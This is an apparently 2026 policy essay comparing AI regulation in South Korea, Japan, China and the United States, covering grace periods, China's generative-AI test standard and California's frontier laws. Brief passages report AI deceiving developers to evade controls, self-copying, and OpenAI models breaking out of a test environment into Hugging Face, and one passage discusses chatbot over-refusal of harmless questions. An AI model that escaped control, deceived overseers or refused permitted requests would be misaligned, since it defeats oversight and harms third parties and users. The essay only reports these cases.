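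The ministry's guidelines instead treat the employer as a "user". The act's duties on notice and protection refer to users, so the developer and the start-up have to protect the employer. The applicant has much less protection, although the guidelines recommend considering people like her.

The ministry was worried about imposing duties on every industry that uses AI. Park also blames the ministry's background, because the part that handles AI grew out of a telecoms regulator. A telephone customer may need protection from a powerful network operator, but a large employer can usually negotiate its own contract with a software start-up, while a job applicant cannot negotiate at all.

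This reading made the rules lighter for employers and heavier for some start-ups. Resellers now have to monitor a system's performance after the sale, although they may never see how the employer uses it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks the act's wording fits employers better than resellers.

The ministry also narrowed the list of high-impact uses. Hiring software counts only if the process is fully automated, so an employer can avoid the category by having a person approve each decision. The ministry said that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars, and presented the rules as preparation for future risks. But the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the duties if they comply with transport law, so very few companies can be subject to the full set today.

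### A grace period without a formal delay

In April 2025, a group of legislators proposed a bill to postpone the regulatory duties for three years, but it failed to win support in committee. The ministry rejected later calls to suspend the duties, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* then delayed enforcement in another way, by promising at least a year without fines. The ministry will also generally hold off on investigations during that period, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act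 designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

The ministry issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the act took effect, and the final guidelines the next day. A small company could not have read them in time, let alone complied. This justifies a period of leniency, though the ministry caused the problem by finishing so late.

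When fines start, the maximum will be 30 million won (about $20,000) for breaches such as failing to tell users about AI or ignoring an order from the ministry. A fine that size would have little effect on a large American developer. The ministry can also order a developer to suspend its service, which would matter much more.

Little enforcement has been publicly visible since January, as one would expect during a grace period. In October, Amazon's cloud division praised South Korea for putting guidance before punishment, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). Amazon is among the companies that benefit from this approach, so its praise is little evidence of whether the public is safer.

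South Korea's government has meanwhile expanded its measures to promote AI. Since 21 July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, and the state has offered more support to people who struggle to use AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Industry was still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI. In August the government published national ethics principles. Experts quoted in Lee's *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) considered them too general to change much by themselves.

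### Complaints from both sides

The ministry defends its approach as "minimum necessary regulation" that leaves room for industry to grow. It runs a help desk for companies that are unsure whether the act covers them. Its case is strongest for products that sector laws already regulate, such as medical devices, because a second set of paperwork may add cost without making patients safer.

South Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, said in January that the act "turns a blind eye" to citizens' safety and human rights. They had wanted it to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does. The country's human rights commission had urged caution about postponing the act's duties and asked the ministry to strengthen its enforcement decree.

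Start-ups objected that the burden was too heavy and that many of them were unprepared. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), published by ITIF, an American think tank that favours innovation, criticised the act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". The start-ups' complaint is partly compatible with the civil society groups' demands, because moving duties from resellers to employers would relieve many start-ups and give applicants more protection.

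In its action plan, finalized in February 2026, South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy tells the ministry to draft amendments that would protect "affected persons" and divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. The council also wants lighter duties for resellers, and warns that overlapping bills from different ministries could damage "national AI competitiveness". Although the council was set up to make the country a leader in AI, it is asking for broader protection, which the ministry had narrowed in the name of lighter regulation. The ministry has formed a task force on the amendments, but Park doubts that all of them will reach the final bill.

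### Japan asks companies to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. According to a Cabinet Office summary, the government argued for the law because Japan lagged in developing and using AI and many citizens were worried about the technology. Officials wanted to promote innovation "while mitigating risks".

The purpose clause of Japan's AI act refers to improving citizens' lives and developing the economy but does not mention safety. In Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the principles that follow include "enhancing international competitiveness" of AI industries. Another principle calls for transparency and other measures because misuse of AI can help criminals, leak personal information and infringe copyright.

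Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, companies that develop, provide or use AI should try to become more efficient and create new industries through "active utilization" of AI. They also "must cooperate" with government measures. The act contains no computation threshold, high-risk category, duty to test a model, or penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes this as a deliberate attempt to encourage investment and experiments.

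A strategic headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every other cabinet minister, implements the law by drafting a national AI plan and coordinating the ministries. It can request documents and explanations from public bodies and, where particularly necessary, ask others for help. This gives AI policy more political weight than a single ministry could, but the headquarters is also responsible for promoting AI, so it too has a dual mandate.

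If AI harms people's rights, the government can study the case and then give companies guidance, advice or information. The act also allows "other necessary measures", but creates no power to fine a company or order it to stop. For example, if a company releases an app that imitates actors' voices without permission, officials can advise it to add safeguards. If the company refuses, officials or the actors have to rely on other laws.

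The government is considering changes to those laws. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) commits the government to explaining how existing law on civil wrongs applies to the unauthorised use of voices, and to examining whether the law on unfair competition needs amending. A 2026 change to data protection law also lets organisations share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work, with penalties for breaking the conditions. Japan is therefore willing to punish companies over AI, but does so through laws on specific harms.

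### What Japan's plans added

On 19 December 2025, the headquarters adopted guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI, and the cabinet approved the first basic plan four days later. The second plan followed in July 2026 because the government thought AI agents had already changed the situation. This plan restates the aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and reports that 180,000 government employees use AI through a shared government system.

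Seventeen of the plan's 80 numbered measures are about governance. Officials are to encourage voluntary steps by companies, expand advice services for people harmed by AI, and help businesses set up ways to handle complaints. The advice services may be useful, but they cannot make a company change its product.

The government also plans to hire more technical staff for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. The institute is to test frontier models for threats to national security and collect information about their flaws. Ministries are to use its results when they revise their rules. Other officials will use frontier models to search for weaknesses in important government computer systems. Japan's approach to safety is thus moving towards testing and cyber defence, as in Britain and the United States.

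Voluntary cooperation may not be permanent. The plan calls for continuous review of AI rules, "including the AI Act", because the risks are becoming more serious. Japan's Cabinet Office cites cyberattacks by AI agents, confusion over who is responsible for an agent's actions, and excessive dependence on AI. This continuous review is the best argument for starting with light rules, provided the government tightens them if companies ignore its advice.

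### The two laws compared

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who implements the law | The science ministry, through a decree and guidelines | A headquarters of the whole cabinet, through a basic plan and guidelines |
| Who bears the duty | Developers and resellers; mostly not the organisations that use AI | Anyone who develops or uses AI in business must cooperate |
| What is measured | Training computation, the type of use and how automated it is | Nothing that triggers a duty; the AI Safety Institute evaluates models |
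| What happens on breach | Orders to correct or suspend, and fines of up to 30 million won; mostly on hold until at least January 2027 | Guidance and advice |
| User education | One of 23 items in the guideline on high-impact duties | Two articles of the act and about four of the plan's 80 measures |

User education is a small part of both programmes. No article title in the Korean act mentions it. The ministry's guideline for high-impact AI lists "education and training" under human oversight, alongside testing, risk analysis and record-keeping. During the grace period, the ministry is also educating companies about the law, but this is different from teaching people to notice an AI system's mistakes.

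Japan gives education more prominence. The government must promote learning about AI, and citizens are to "endeavor to deepen their understanding and interest" in it. The plan's four measures cover retraining for workers (including those in essential services), better information literacy in schools, and teaching that keeps pupils from losing skills by depending on AI. The last is a safety aim, but most of the plan is about using and building AI.

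South Korea is better evidence than Japan for the claim that competitiveness clauses reduce safety to a matter of users' competence. Japan's law appears to fit the claim because it includes education but places no duties on developers. However, Japan never had such duties to remove, and its newest safety work is mostly technical. South Korea's legislators did impose duties, which the ministry then cut back while the purpose article stayed the same. That article allowed the cuts but did not require them. Park attributes them to overlapping rules, an international shift towards lighter regulation and the government's ambition to be one of the world's top three AI powers.

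The Korean guidelines rely on users to oversee hiring software. If a recruiter approves each rejection, the software generally falls outside the high-impact rules, and the ministry reads the act as not requiring the employer to train her. In the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. A Korean recruiter who did the same would reject qualified applicants, and because she had approved each rejection, nobody would have been required to check the software.

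## China's generative AI rules

China has no general AI law like South Korea's or Japan's. Legislators dropped one from their 2025 agenda in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules, according to China Briefing (2026). The main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. A technical standard turns the measures' broad duties into test questions and pass marks, which makes it unusually easy to see what Chinese officials count as safe.

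### Equal weight for development and security

Article 3 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security". The word translated as "security", *anquan*, also means safety, so the article can cover a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a drug as well as a threat to the state. Article 3 doesn't rank its two aims, so an official could cite it to defend either a stricter rule or a looser one. Britain's financial regulator, by contrast, has to put consumer protection ahead of growth.

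The Interim Measures rank below statutes, but in October 2025 China's legislature put both aims into a statute by adding an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. Under the article, the state supports basic research and algorithms and promotes building data resources and computing power (China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025)). The article also calls for better ethics rules and stronger risk monitoring. It describes what the state will do and gives developers no specific duty. Other parts of the amendment affect companies more directly by raising fines for breaching cybersecurity obligations (Library of Congress' *China* (2026)).

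### How the Interim Measures softened

The CAC's April 2023 draft of the measures had one article supporting innovation, and the final text has three. These three articles contain the "equal emphasis" formula, encourage the use of generative AI in every industry, and promote Chinese algorithms and chips. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call them "pro-business" and think many of the changes to the draft came from feedback by companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. The agencies that issued the final text with the CAC included the planning, science and industry ministries, which are responsible for promoting AI.

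The table compares the final text with Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "Effective measures" to increase them |
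| Research and internal use | Possibly covered | Exempt if the public gets no service |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months | Stop, remove, correct and report it, with no deadline for retraining |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
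| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, but no fines |

Under the draft, a company whose chatbot told a patient the wrong dose would have broken the rule, however hard it had tried to prevent the mistake. The final text instead requires the company to show that it took effective steps to make its answers more accurate. Every model makes some mistakes, so no developer could have met the draft's standard, and the CAC would probably have had to relax it even if it had no interest in competitiveness.

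The exemption for research and internal use is harder to explain that way. Under the Interim Measures, a hospital has no duties when it gives its nurses a chatbot that patients never see, and neither does a developer that uses a very capable model in its own laboratory. However, the draft may not have covered pure research either. Huang and colleagues translate it as applying to research, development and use, but the Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering development only if it leads to a public service.

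The missing fine matters least because it would have been about $1,400 to $14,000, a trivial amount for a large technology company. Regulators can also still suspend a service or impose fines under other laws.

The rules on political content became stricter in some respects. The agencies expanded the list of prohibited output to include content that endangers national security or harms "the nation's image", and they applied the list to users of generative AI as well as the companies that provide it. But they removed a vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, and replaced a ban on "false information" with one on "fake and harmful information", which leaves more room for harmless errors.

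China's rules give a little support to the claim that competitiveness reduces safety to a matter of users' competence. The agencies left companies' duty to guide users' understanding of AI almost unchanged, while they weakened the duties on accuracy. But they also limited protection against over-reliance to minors, so not every measure aimed at users survived intact.

China's rules on AI companions, which hold emotional conversations with users, changed in a similar way between December 2025 and April 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026) reports that officials added the word "promotion" to a chapter title and expanded the list of encouraged uses. They also dropped a costly requirement for a human to take over when, for example, a user talks about suicide. Companies must instead intervene as necessary and contact a guardian or emergency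 contact. But officials also banned virtual partners for minors, which the draft had not done, so the added promotion language didn't prevent stricter rules for children.

### Thirty-one risks and 2,000 questions

Companies must assess the security of a service and register its algorithms if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This wording is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. By the end of 2025, companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models, according to China Briefing.

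The assessment relies on a standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A first version appeared in February 2024, and the current national standard took effect in November 2025. Companies including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company complies with binding rules.

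*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) lists 31 risks in five groups. To test for them, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography | 400 |
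| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, unhelpful answers | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose which risks the other 870 questions cover. It must update the bank monthly. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it weekly. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for the other three groups.

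Political content is prominent in these requirements, but the first group also covers violence and pornography, and discrimination has the largest minimum number of questions. The Chinese standard is broader in this respect than the published American and British tests, which leave out bias.

The standard also sets tests for training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Testers then check at least 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be free of such content. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, at least 98 percent must pass.

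### A chatbot takes the test

Suppose a company wants to launch a general chatbot, which people will also ask about medicines. Testers draw 1,000 questions from the bank, and a person checks whether any answer contains one of the 31 risks. Software checks the answers to another 1,000. In each set, at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the risks. The testers also draw 300 questions from a bank of questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer, and 300 from a bank of questions that it should answer.

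| Test | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, checked by a person | At least 900 of 1,000 | 930 | 918 |
| Clean answers, checked by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 940 | 925 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 291 | 287 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 15 of 300 | 24 | 12 |

On its first attempt, the chatbot does well on the first three tests but refuses 8 percent of the harmless questions, above the limit of 5 percent. It fails because a service has to pass every part. The company then loosens the filter, and the chatbot passes, although it now gives slightly more bad answers.

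The pass mark for clean answers is an average across all the risks, so a chatbot can pass despite a serious weakness in one of them. The question bank needs only 20 questions on grossly inaccurate answers, so about ten would appear in a sample of 1,000. The chatbot could give the wrong dose in all ten and still pass if it failed no more than 90 of the other questions. The standard calls for extra protection in medical services but sets no pass mark for it. Political and discriminatory content, by contrast, gets a second check through the questions that the chatbot should refuse.

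The company can also write its own questions, so it has an incentive to write easy ones. In a note on the standard, CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

### Why harmless questions need answers

Without the 5 percent limit on refusals, a company could pass the other tests with a chatbot that refused everything. The limit protects the product's usefulness within a safety test, and it is the closest Chinese practice comes to putting a number on the formula of equal emphasis. The standard also counts an answer that "cannot help the user" as one of the 31 risks.

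Regulators may also have had a political reason for the limit on refusals. The harmless questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and only specialised models may leave out subjects outside their field. The company behind a general chatbot therefore can't avoid political trouble by having it deflect every question about China. The chatbot has to answer without harming the national image. The American testing center counted DeepSeek's repetition of official Chinese narratives as a flaw, whereas a Chinese tester might fail a chatbot for contradicting them.

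### Loss of control and weapons

The first version of the standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It gave them no test for these risks, and the passage is missing from the 2025 standard, whose list of 31 risks does not mention loss of control or weapons. A tester might treat instructions for making nerve gas as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but no company has to include a question about nerve gas in its tests.

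The committee has dealt with these dangers mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from September 2024, as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the revision, released a year later, as treating catastrophic risks in much more depth than the first version. The revision calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" that could stop a system in an emergency. It also warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and proposes keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data.

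The revised framework is weaker on open-weight models. It warns that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but offers little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call this "unsatisfying". The gap matters because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

The framework isn't binding, but it could lead to binding tests, because the committee turned parts of the first version into finished standards within about a year, including some on labelling AI-generated content. In July 2026 the committee published a draft standard that would sort AI applications into five risk levels, but the consultation runs until September 2027. Officials have also approved a project to write a mandatory standard for AI agents, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*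 (2026).

The Interim Measures exempt research, but one binding rule already covers it. Since April 2026, ten government bodies have required companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The final rule is stricter than its draft, which asked for committees only "where conditions permit". Because the committees review plans, they may not find out what the finished model can do. China has not yet published a binding test of whether a model can escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

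### What counts as a safe service

For now, a generative AI service in China counts as safe mainly if its answers pass these tests. The company that provides the service does most of the work, and users do little. The standard requires training only for the annotators who label a company's data.

The wording about development probably had little effect on the political content of the tests. The term "illegal and unhealthy information" comes from internet rules that the CAC wrote in 2019, four years before the Interim Measures. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motivation for China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect that to continue. The push for development had more influence on how strict the rules are. Companies no longer have to guarantee accurate answers, and they have to keep their chatbots useful.

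## California's frontier law and the bills in Congress

The United States has no national law that sets safety duties for companies building frontier models. California has had a state law that does so since January 2026, and its legislators introduced it with a statement that the state leads the world in AI. In Washington, American leadership in AI became a reason to override state laws like California's. That began to change during 2026, and the three main bills before Congress in December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

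### Senate Bill 1047 and the governor's veto

California's legislature passed its first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. It would also have required them to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

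The bill also offered AI researchers and start-ups access to CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), a statement from the bill's co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, describes the bill as combining this access with "basic safety guardrails".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have put "California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk".

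State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it applied to any developer doing business in California. A company could not have escaped it by moving its offices to Texas unless it also gave up its Californian customers. This weakens the argument that companies would leave the state, but not the argument that the bill would slow them down wherever they were.

Most of Newsom's message was about the bill's design. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. The first objection is a reason to cover more models, which would have burdened more companies. He also cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the evidence regulation needed.

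### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53, followed their recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto and titled the announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

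| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required | Required, published and updated yearly |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No limit on release |
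| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Dropped |
| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Required | Dropped |
| Incident report | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first harmful violation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
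| CalCompute | Included | Included |

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for using computation as a threshold, yet he signed a law with the same figure. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The new law differed mainly in how much the state could demand of companies above the threshold.

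Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large frontier developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment and whether outsiders helped;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company;
- report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services;
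- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, without retaliation.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lists weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control among the possible causes. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and must also publish reports on their models, though with less detail than larger developers.

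The duty to follow the framework gives the law some force. If a company promises to hold back any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon, then releases one, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the law doesn't require the company to make this promise, and the company can later weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in 2026, so the company might have had no duty to report it under this law.

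### The emergency office

California's legislators avoided giving one agency a dual mandate. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, receives the incident reports and has no mission to promote the AI industry. A consortium within a different agency plans CalCompute, which is meant under *SB 53* to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". This split removes one reason for officials to go easy on developers. But an emergency office probably has few people who can tell whether a developer's risk assessment is sound.

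Outsiders can see little of what the state has done with the law since January 2026. The legislature exempted incident reports and risk assessments from public records requests, partly to protect trade secrets and security. The emergency office and the attorney general do not have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027, when the state's technology department must also start recommending changes to definitions such as the computing threshold. There have been no public fines so far, which could mean either that companies are complying or that nobody has checked whether they are.

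*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. For that to happen, other governments will need to know more about how the law works than they can learn from the statute.

### How leadership became an argument against state laws

In his December 2025 order, Trump argued for overriding state AI laws. He wrote that American companies must be free to innovate for the country to win the AI race, and that 50 different sets of state rules make this harder, especially for start-ups. He concluded that the country needed a single, "minimally burdensome" national framework.

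The argument against different rules supports a single set of rules, but those rules could be as strict as California's or stricter. Only the further claim that regulation itself slows innovation supports light rules. The concern for start-ups also applies poorly to SB 53, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

Frontier developers also face far fewer than 50 conflicting rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, compares the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can often satisfy several states by following the strictest rule. For example, a company that reports incidents within 72 hours, as New York requires, will also meet California's normal deadline. The burden would grow if more states passed laws and some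 required things that others forbade.

The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump also told his advisers to draft recommendations for Congress.

The White House published those recommendations in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security, and advised against creating a new AI regulator. It also proposed protections for children and more AI training for workers. These proposals fairly closely match the claim that competitiveness leaves safety to users, because they would have removed state duties on developers while expanding training. The match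 is only partial, since AI companies would have had to provide some of the protections for children.

### The duties offered in exchange

Votes in Congress to override state AI laws were hard to find. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. Supporters of an override therefore had to offer something in return for votes.

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill to put the testing center into law, released a much larger draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the override could have covered all three state frontier laws.

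In exchange, private verifiers would have audited the largest developers twice a year and reported to the testing center. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies affected. According to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block the release of a model that a verifier found too dangerous. The draft therefore included outside audits and a way to stop a release, two protections California had given up after the veto.

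The article defends private verifiers by arguing that nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe, so tests have to be invented quickly and rebuilt as models change. Several competing organisations might do that faster than one small government office. But a developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to look for a lenient one, so the reliability of the checks would depend heavily on how strictly the government licensed verifiers.

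Smaller frontier developers would have had lighter duties, including reporting incidents within 15 days. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that a well-funded company with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, could escape the audits while building a very capable model.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft included measures on AI education and the workforce in addition to the audits, and it did not offer training as a replacement for the state duties.

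House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it turned the existing floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but did not think this justified overriding the states.

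*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed by then, but "net-negative as written" because its override of state law was so broad. It could have removed state protections without providing a federal equivalent. For example, California also requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. An override of laws on AI development might have ended that requirement too, and an author could not learn from an audit for catastrophic risks whether a company had trained a model on her books.

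In July, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by the Florida Republican Scott Franklin and others, moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's duties. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI". He was now citing AI leadership as a reason to impose duties on developers, though he still wanted uniform national standards rather than a patchwork of state rules.

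Senators were negotiating a similar trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

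### Three bills in December 2026

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The comparison below draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
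|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, according to sponsors | July version: prevent catastrophe, give developers clear rules and keep the US lead | "much-needed oversight" of the most dangerous AI development | Federal safety requirements for frontier AI |
| Implementing body | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
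| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes; every covered model needs approval before release | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Stronger state laws | Stay | Stay | Stay |

All three bills would go further than SB 53 by letting the government stop a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act would create the kind of licence that Trump declined to authorise in Executive Order 14409.

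The SAFE AI Act is the hardest to reconcile with a race for leadership. It would let the testing center limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. If OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems again, that company could have a claim against OpenAI without showing that anyone ordered the attack.

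Rep. Sara Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, valued the room it left for her state's own safeguards. Leaving state laws alone can therefore attract both safety groups and conservatives who distrust federal power.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in early 2027, companies would not face most of its duties until the second half of 2028. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, though.

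All three bills would place the regulator in a department whose job is to promote American business. A Commerce Secretary who wanted American companies to stay ahead could decline to block a model or set a low standard for approval. Binding standards and outside verifiers would make this harder to hide, but none of the bills would follow California in giving the work to an agency with no stake in the industry's growth.

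The White House has begun to ask for some of the same things. According to Hashim and colleagues, its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Newsom had vetoed a similar requirement two years earlier.

### Why some leadership texts keep developer duties

Both California bills open with findings that the state leads the world in AI innovation and research, and both include CalCompute, so their statements about leadership do not explain the difference between them. The governor rejected the bill that could have stopped a release and signed SB 53, which relied mostly on disclosure. Leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 burdened them much less. Competitiveness arguments probably helped to narrow the duties towards transparency by developers rather than training for users.

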